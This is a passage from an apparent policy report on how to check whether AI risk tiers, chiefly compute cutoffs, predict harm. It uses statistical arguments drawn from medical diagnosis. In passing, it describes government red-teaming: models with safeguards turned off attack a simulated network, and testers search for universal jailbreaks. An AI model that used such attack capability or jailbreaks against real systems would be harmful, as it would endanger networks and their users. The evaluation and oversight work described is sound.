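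A compute tier doesn't have this problem, because a model's compute doesn't depend on how well it attacks a network. However, the nine models in AISI's April results were probably all above the EU's cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that even the two weakest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above it. Without models below the cutoff, the exercise can't show whether the cutoff separates dangerous models from safe ones.

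A simulated attack is also only indirect evidence of real harm. In the December exercise, AISI turned off the models' safeguards, the network was small, and no security staff responded, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A set-up error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

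The tiers look much less distinct in another evaluator's results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. It also reports that Astra could not breach fully hardened targets. The two models are 100 percentage points apart on AISI's harder exercise but only one point apart on Irregular's evasion measure. A researcher who chose the outcome after seeing both results could make the tiers look excellent or useless.

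### Expert judgement

Experts can give an opinion on any model, even one too new to have an incident record, but two recent forecasts show how inaccurate expert opinion can be.

Before the laboratory trial's results were known, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 percent of participants would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The second figure was much too high, since the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the AI group is about 13 percent. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to underestimate how hard the tasks were. They could still have been right about AI's relative effect, because they expected it to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that effect.

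AISI made the opposite mistake when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its harder exercise. According to Diario TI, the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the network's design and found no complete route to the target. Because experts overestimated what people could do with AI in a laboratory but underestimated what AI could do on a network, a regulator couldn't correct both errors by lowering every forecast.

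Two forecasts are too few to measure how accurate experts are. Asking more people about the same event wouldn't help, because even 200 forecasts of one trial can be checked against only one result. Experts who rate how dangerous models are should also not know each model's tier, since knowing that a model is in the upper tier may lead them to rate it as more dangerous. Hiding the tier may be impossible for famous models, however.

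### How a tier changes its own outcomes

Regulators and developers test upper-tier models more thoroughly, so they find more problems in them. Suppose each of two tiers causes 10 incidents a year. If investigators discover eight in the upper tier and two in the lower one, this detection bias will make the upper tier look four times as dangerous.

AISI's April comparison could mislead in a similar way. AISI let the newest models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt but stopped GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 million. Models kept making progress as the limit rose, so comparing each model's best result would exaggerate the gap between old and new models. Comparing all the models at 10 million tokens is fairer.

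Differences in use can also distort the comparison. Suppose an upper-tier model has 200 million users and causes 12 incidents in a year, while a lower-tier model has 10 million users and causes three. The upper-tier model causes four times as many incidents, but only 0.06 per million users, versus 0.3 for the lower-tier model. Total incidents are the right measure if the tier is meant to predict total harm, but incidents per user are closer if it is meant to predict how dangerous a model is each time someone uses it.

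Safeguards usually make the upper tier look safer. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Strong safeguards could make the upper tier's incident rate lower than the lower tier's. Suppose that without safeguards, 20 percent of upper-tier models and 4 percent of lower-tier models would cause a serious incident. If safeguards in the upper tier prevent nine out of 10 of its incidents, its rate falls to 2 percent, half that of the lower tier. The cutoff would seem to have failed, although it had correctly placed the more dangerous models in the upper tier. A regulator who therefore removed the safeguard requirements could bring the 20 percent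 rate back.

Statins caused the same problem in the cholesterol study, by preventing some of the heart attacks that the equations were meant to predict.

Researchers can avoid safeguard bias by testing models with their safeguards off, as AISI did. Hong and colleagues also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Such tests measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, but not how much harm the public version causes. Both matter to regulators, so researchers should report which version they tested.

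More testing and more use tend to raise the upper tier's incident count, while safeguards tend to lower it. Without measuring all three, nobody can tell whether the recorded difference between tiers is too large or too small.

### What small numbers can show

Even perfect records would say little if they covered only a few models. Suppose a regulator follows 12 models for a year and none causes harm. If each model's true chance of causing harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^12. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

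p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22 percent

So as many as one in five models like these could be harmful. The table gives the bound for larger groups.

| Models followed, none harmful | 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For all but the smallest groups, dividing three by the number of models gives nearly the same answer.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If none of them had caused harm by then, the upper bound on the risk per model would still be 1.8 percent. If missing a harmful model is 1,000 times as bad as briefly checking a harmless one, a check is justified at a risk of 0.1 percent, so a record with no harm would not be enough to justify ending the checks.

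These bounds also assume that the models are independent. Models from the same developer often share data, methods and safeguards, so 12 models from three companies provide less information than 12 unrelated ones.

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because it depends only on the harmful systems. In the invented group of 100 systems, the original cutoff caught eight of the 10 harmful ones. That is a sensitivity of 80 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 44 to 97 percent, so the cutoff could be missing more than half of harmful systems or hardly any. Adding 1,000 harmless systems wouldn't narrow the interval. If the group had 100 harmful systems and the cutoff caught 80, the interval would run from 71 to 87 percent.

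Results from repeated runs of one model are similarly uncertain. The first version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step exercise in three of 10 attempts, and the newer version finished it in six of 10. If the two were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur about 37 percent of the time. The newer version also completed a second exercise that the first version had failed, which is better evidence of improvement.

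### Testing a random sample below the cutoff

Thoroughly testing only upper-tier models can't reveal risks in models below the cutoff. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability is not the same as high risk, and that a weaker model can still have dangerous tendencies. Yet the paper's proposal relies on capability to decide which models need expensive safety tests. Every model would get a cheap first check of its capability, which would also look for signs of manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below a cutoff and showed no warning signs would generally skip the remaining tests, unless they were intended for use in a high-risk field.

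Testing mainly the models above the cutoff saves money, but it leaves the outcome unmeasured for most models below it. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion "verification bias." In the hypothetical group of 100 systems, a regulator who tested only the 17 above the original cutoff would miss the two harmful ones among the 83 below it and calculate a sensitivity of 100 percent instead of 80.

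Testing a random sample of the 83 would correct this on average. If the regulator tests 20 of them, each harmful system in the sample represents about four (83 ÷ 20) in the whole lower tier.

| Harmful systems found in a sample of 20 | Chance | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 66% |
| 2 | 6% | 49% |

No possible result is close to the true 80 percent, and the most likely result is the same wrong one as before. The regulator would have to test 57 of the 83 systems to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the two harmful ones.

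A regulator can do better by testing a larger share of the most suspicious models. Suppose 23 of the 83 are unusually efficient or just below the cutoff. The regulator could test all 23 and a random 10 of the other 60, counting each harmful model among the 23 once and each harmful model in the random sample six times. If both harmful models were among the 23, the regulator would find them and calculate the correct sensitivity, but the estimate would still be unreliable if they were among the other 60.

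AISI has run its 32-step exercise on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which have lagged behind the most advanced models. Testing selected models can show that some outside the leading group are dangerous, but AISI would also need to test a random sample to estimate how many are.

### Comparing models just above and just below

Two models trained with 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should be about equally dangerous, but only the second is above the EU's cutoff. If incidents suddenly become rarer just above the cutoff, the duties that apply there are a likely reason. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, can help separate the effect of being in a tier from the underlying risk.

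Comparing models just above and just below a cutoff can't show whether compute predicts harm. If compute is a good tier variable, risk rises steadily with it, so these models would differ very little in risk without the tier's duties. Researchers also need data on models far from the cutoff.

The design also needs incidents to be reported the same way on both sides of the cutoff. If only upper-tier providers must report incidents, reports could jump at the cutoff even if the duties had prevented some incidents. Developers may also deliberately stay just below the cutoff, and these developers may differ from the rest. A cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP would be a warning sign, as would a jump in incidents at the cutoff among models released before the duties began.

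There are also far too few models near the cutoff, with only six on Epoch AI's list between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By the formula for the laboratory trial, detecting a fall in the harm rate from 10 percent to 5 percent would take about 430 models on each side of the cutoff, and even a fall from 30 percent to 5 percent would take about 33 on each side. For now, the method would work better with outcomes that researchers can measure in every model, such as how often safeguards fail in a standard test.

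### Using intermediate outcomes

Intermediate outcomes are steps towards harm that occur often enough to count. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the laboratory tasks, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. AISI similarly counts how many steps of an attack a model completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in none of 10, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

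Trials that measure more common outcomes also need fewer participants. If the true success rates at growing cells were those Hong and colleagues observed, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. That is less than half the number needed to detect a doubling from 5 to 10 percent on the main endpoint.

An intermediate outcome may not lead to the final one. Before the trial began, AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. In the laboratory, people who used the models got somewhat further through the work than people who didn't, but no more of them finished. A tier tested only against written biology questions could therefore look like a much better predictor of harm than it is. Before relying on an intermediate outcome, researchers should measure it and a later outcome in the same study and check that groups that differ on the first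 also differ on the second.

### Using the number of users as a tier variable

The number of users could help define a tier as well as adjust its incident rates. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act allows cutoffs to consider how many users a model may affect. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to do this. It defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact directly with the model. People who only read an article the model wrote don't count, because otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user.

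Companies that offer models to the public would report their user numbers each month, and the regulator would add them up for each model. Only companies with many users, probably thousands, would have to report. A model's reach would count toward placing it in the systemic-risk tier only above a higher cutoff, probably in the millions of users. Röttger and colleagues don't give an exact figure because nobody has the data to choose one, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first.

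The counts would be imperfect. A business that builds an app on a model may appear as one user even if the app has thousands, so the business would have to report its own users too. Some people would be counted more than once because they use the same model through several companies, though the researchers think this would make little difference.

Unlike the laboratory trial and the simulated attacks, their proposal addresses political bias, stereotypes and misinformation, which could affect society if a widely used model influenced each person slightly. They think these harms are almost certainly happening already but that a model's wide reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. A widely used model doesn't have to be among the most advanced, so a cutoff based on compute or capability could miss it.

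Total harm of this kind is roughly the number of users multiplied by the average effect on each. If a model misleads one user in 1,000, it misleads 10 people when it has 10,000 users and 50,000 people when it has 50 million. A tier based on user numbers predicts total harm well only if the effect per user is similar across models. Incident reports would probably not capture such small effects, so researchers would have to measure them in experiments with models above and below the cutoff.

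The proposal also leaves out people who run a downloaded model privately, because they are too few to change the totals. That makes sense for gradual effects on society, but it would be a serious omission in a tier meant to predict cyberattacks or biological weapons, where one user could be enough to cause the harm.

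## What should be checked before and after a cutoff is changed?

Regulators will have to revise AI cutoffs before anyone has enough outcome data to judge the old ones. Medical panels often do the same when they change the definition of a disease. In 2017 an international group published a checklist for these panels, and much of it would also suit an AI regulator. The checklist covers only what to find out before a change, so regulators will need another source for what to check afterward.

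### The medical checklist

*Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) explains that panels had no guidelines for changing a disease definition. Panels frequently widened definitions, which labels more people as ill and can harm them. An earlier study, *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined the most recent US panels to rule on the definitions of 14 common conditions, and all the panels proposed changes. Few such panels reported the possible harms, according to *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*. Among panels whose publications disclosed members' interests, about 75 percent of members had multiple financial ties to drug companies in the field.

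The left column below paraphrases the checklist's eight questions. The right column adapts them to AI.

| Question for a medical panel | Equivalent for an AI tier |
|---|---|
| 1. How do the old and new definitions differ? | Does the cutoff, the scale or the counting rule change? |
| 2. How will the number of people with the disease change? | How many models and developers will change tier? |
| 3. What prompted the change? | Is the reason more efficient training, a shortage of staff or new evidence of risk? |
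| 4. Does the new definition predict important outcomes better? | Do the new tiers separate harmful models from harmless ones better? |
| 5. Is the new definition repeatable and accurate? | Would two assessors put the same model in the same tier? |
| 6. What is the added benefit for people classified by the new definition? | How much harm do the duties prevent in the models that move? |
| 7. What is the added harm for them? | How much do the duties cost for those models? |
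| 8. What is the balance? | Which is larger, given how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm? |

A small change to a cutoff can greatly change how many people exceed it. In *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis*, Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues (2025) calculated how many US adults exceed different cutoffs for fasting blood sugar. Lowering the cutoff by about a fifth, from 126 to 100 milligrams per deciliter, raises the share of adults above it from 12 to 61 percent.

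Panels don't seem to have used the checklist much. In 2019 the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) drafted guidance that proposed drug treatment for mild high blood pressure in people with a 10 percent risk of cardiovascular disease over 10 years, down from 20 percent. Haase, Gyuricza and Brodersen, in *New hypertension guidance risks overdiagnosis and overtreatment*, compared the draft with the checklist and found that it covered one item adequately (how the definitions differ), one inadequately (the reasons for the change) and the other six not at all.

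*Incremental benefits and harms of the 2017 ... high blood pressure guideline* (Bell, Doust and Glasziou, 2018) applied the checklist to a US change that, according to Joule, a Canadian Medical Association company, gave 31 million more adults a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Haase and colleagues report that the review found most of the new patients would not benefit from the label. The guideline panel probably had little chance to use the checklist, which came out the same year as the guideline.

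In these cases, outsiders used the checklist to judge a panel's work. Doust and Glasziou, who helped write the checklist, carried out some of the reviews. Reviewers who already think definitions are too wide may be harsher than neutral ones. None of these reviews tests whether a panel that uses the checklist writes a better definition.

The most useful example for AI predates the checklist. In 2013 the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses changed its definition of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Symptoms now had to begin before age 12 instead of age 7, and the early symptoms no longer had to cause impairment. *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset criterion* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined the evidence. The committee had based its estimate of how many more children would qualify on one study of 2,322 British twins, in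 which the later age added two children to the 66 who already met the criteria. That study didn't test the effect of dropping the impairment requirement. Sanders and colleagues also found 14 studies comparing people with early and late symptoms, but none followed the people affected by the change, those who qualified only under the new definition.

### What does not carry over

An AI regulator has only dozens of models to check, so it can list the ones that would change tier more easily than a medical panel can find the affected patients among millions. But the fourth question is much harder to answer for AI, because there are so few models and recorded incidents.

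The questions about benefit and harm also need to change for AI tiers. A patient receives both the benefit and the side effects of a treatment, so a panel can ask patients how they weigh the two. With an AI tier, the developer pays for the duties, while other people bear most of the risk. The regulator therefore has to decide for itself how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm, and defend that figure in public.

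Doust and colleagues worried about definitions becoming too wide. Raising the EU's cutoff would instead narrow its upper tier, so the main danger is that a harmful model loses its safeguards. Developers can also adjust their training or reports to suit a new cutoff, which the checklist does not cover.

A tier's boundary can shift without an announcement. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* lists three ways a disease's classification can change: a new formal definition, new tests, or a shift in the implicit threshold that doctors apply. The European Commission could cause the third kind by accepting more developers' arguments that their models don't belong in the tier, while leaving the official cutoff at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission should record such a shift as a redefinition.

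### Before the change

The regulator should first state what the tier is for, so that nobody later presents a change made to reduce the workload as an improvement in predicting harm.

It should then choose the outcome and decide how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, and publish both choices before working out which models would change tiers. An official who already knows that a higher cutoff would free a particular company from a tier's requirements may favor a weighting that supports that cutoff.

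Next, the regulator should classify the same models under the old and new cutoffs, using the same compute figures or test scores. It should put the results in a reclassification table and add outcomes where they exist. If the counting rule is also changing, the regulator should classify the models under all four combinations of old and new cutoffs and counting rules.

The last step is to examine the models that would change tiers. Epoch AI's list had 23 models with compute estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, few enough to test every one. The tests should run with safeguards off and with the best available software. The regulator should also find out how many users each model has and whether anyone can download it. It should ask which safeguards the developer would drop once the duties ended, because a good safety record under the duties is weak evidence about what will happen without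 them.

It helps to run the same tests on the models that would leave the upper tier, some that would stay in it, and some that were already below it. If the models that would leave perform like those already below, the case for moving them down is stronger.

### After the change

The regulator should keep classifying models under both the old and new cutoffs for a set period, such as two years. Incident counts alone are unlikely to show in that time whether the models that left the tier are low-risk. If 23 models left the tier and none caused an incident in the first year, the 95 percent upper bound on their yearly risk would still be 12 percent. A second clean year would lower it to about 6 percent, even if we generously assume that each model's two years are independent observations. The regulator should therefore also track something it can measure in every model, such as how often safeguards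 fail in a standard test.

Models that leave a tier are harder to follow because leaving can end the duty to report incidents. AGORA's text of California's SB 53, for example, encourages developers to report critical incidents involving models below its compute cutoff but doesn't require it. The best arrangement would lift the expensive duties first and keep incident reporting until the follow-up ends. In the EU, this might need the developer's agreement, since Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds but doesn't provide for lifting only some of the duties.

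Finally, the regulator should report trends under one constant definition. In this invented example, it raises the cutoff between the first and second years.

| | Models with an incident, year 1 | Models with an incident, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, old cutoff | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Upper tier, new cutoff | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

The incident rate fell from the first year to the second under either cutoff. But a regulator that used the old cutoff for the first year and the new one for the second would report a rise from 20 to 33 percent.

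The measurements need to stay constant too. In *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022) suggest that repeated changes to the definition of autism may explain its rise among US children, from 6.7 per 1,000 in 2000 to 18.5 in 2016. But they list no new edition of the diagnostic manual between 1994 and 2013, and the rate more than doubled between 2000 and 2012, so the formal changes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also mention that doctors may have started looking harder for autism, which would raise the recorded rate under any definition. An AI regulator can guard against this problem by repeating a fixed set of tests every year alongside its newest ones.

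### One model that leaves the tier

Suppose a company trained a model called Alder with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder is in the EU's upper tier now and would leave it if the cutoff rose to 10^26.

The regulator judges that missing a serious incident the tier's duties would have prevented is 200 times as bad as imposing a year of duties needlessly. The threshold probability is then 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5 percent a year, so Alder should be released only if its risk is lower than that.

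From experience with similar models, the regulator estimates a 10 percent chance that Alder has a dangerous capability. If it does, the chance of a preventable incident within a year is also 10 percent. Alder's risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so its current duties should stay in place for now.

The regulator then runs a test that detects 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Alder passes. The chance that it is dangerous anyway is

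(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4 percent

| Evidence about Alder | Chance of a dangerous capability | Yearly risk of a preventable incident | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 1.0% | Keep the duties |
| Passes a weak test that detects 40% of dangerous models | 6.9% | 0.7% | Keep the duties |
| Passes the stronger test | 2.4% | 0.2% | Release |
| Fails the stronger test | 47% | 4.7% | Keep the duties |
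| Passes the stronger test, then gains four times as many users | 2.4% | 1.0% | Restore the duties |

The last row assumes that the chance of an incident rises in proportion to the number of users. Other reasons to restore the duties would be a new technique that brought out a dangerous ability the test had missed, or an update that gave Alder new skills.

A first year without incidents would be weak evidence that releasing Alder was right. Even a dangerous model has a 90 percent chance of causing no incident in a year, so an incident-free year would only lower the chance that Alder is dangerous from 2.4 to 2.2 percent.

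These inputs are invented, and a real regulator would have to estimate them. If the initial chance of a dangerous capability were 25 percent instead of 10, Alder's risk after passing the stronger test would be about 0.7 percent, and Alder should keep its duties. The regulator should also demand stronger evidence if the company plans to make Alder downloadable, because restoring the duties later would not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

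The Commission could return Alder to the tier without changing the cutoff. Article 51 lets it add an individual model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel.

Incidents in several of the models released from the tier would be evidence against the new cutoff. Suppose 23 models were released and each had a yearly risk of exactly 0.5 percent, the most the regulator would accept. At least one would cause an incident in 11 percent of years, and two or more would do so in only 0.6 percent. The regulator could announce beforehand that a preventable incident in one model would return it to the tier and lead to new tests of the others, and that incidents in two models within a year would bring back the old cutoff.

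### What the existing reviews require

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the cutoff "when necessary" but gives no schedule and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, no automatic formula. It also doesn't mention harm found in models on either side of the cutoff as a reason for a change.

California has a yearly schedule, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires the department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a deadline every January until 2039 and showed nothing filed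 as of August 2026.

The same law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, also starting on January 1, 2027. The report could supply the missing outcomes, but it will anonymize and combine the figures, so outsiders probably won't be able to match incidents to models' compute. The law lets the office share the original incident reports with other state agencies. If the Department of Technology received them, it could check whether incidents cluster above the cutoff, but the law doesn't require the two agencies to work together.

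Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the cutoff twice a year, with the option of an extra review after an important development. Each review should consider how many models the cutoff covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become, but none of these measures risk. They separately suggest that if repeated evaluations found little risk, that would be a sign that the cutoff is too low. This does test the cutoff against risk. But evaluating only the models above the cutoff can't reveal dangerous models below it, so this check can support raising the cutoff much better than lowering it.

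Neither Article 51 nor California's review section requires officials to list the models that would change tiers or to track them afterward. Officials could do both under current law, at least for models whose developers cooperate.

### How often should a cutoff change?

AI changes fast, which is a reason to revise cutoffs often, but a regulator that adjusted its cutoff twice a year would often be correcting for a change it couldn't measure. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a cutoff drifts by a factor of 1.7 in six months. But nobody knows the rate well. Ho and colleagues estimated an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which implies a six-month drift of anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5.

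Frequent changes also make planning difficult. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know about one to three weeks before a model's final pre-training begins that it will pass a cutoff. If training then takes four months, a new cutoff could put the model in a different tier halfway through. The regulator could avoid this by announcing changes well ahead and applying them only to training that starts after a certain date.

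Advance notice, however, gives developers time to adapt. If the EU announced that its cutoff would rise to 10^26 FLOP in six months, a company planning to release a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model in four months could delay it by two months and avoid the extra duties. If the cutoff were instead due to fall, companies could rush to start training under the old rule. Applying the lower cutoff to every model, whenever its training began, would remove the reason to rush, but it would also subject many older models to the extra duties, which is why Erben and colleagues are reluctant to lower the cutoff at all.

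Developers can also change what they report. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of training compute gives developers a reason to choose designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on reported figures in the EU, the US or the UK. Cloud companies' billing records could already provide one, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records would not cover developers that use their own data centers.

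Erben and colleagues recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This check alone can't distinguish a false report from a real advance in efficiency, but the regulator has good reason to look at both. They also recommend protected channels for employees to report violations.

Changing the cutoff every six months would also complicate the follow-up, because a two-year study of the models that changed tier would span several more changes, and developers might behave differently after each one. The regulator could still review the evidence twice a year, as Erben and colleagues propose, but change the cutoff only when the evidence meets a standard the regulator has published in advance. If a dangerous model appeared below the cutoff between revisions, the Commission could add it to the tier by individual decision.
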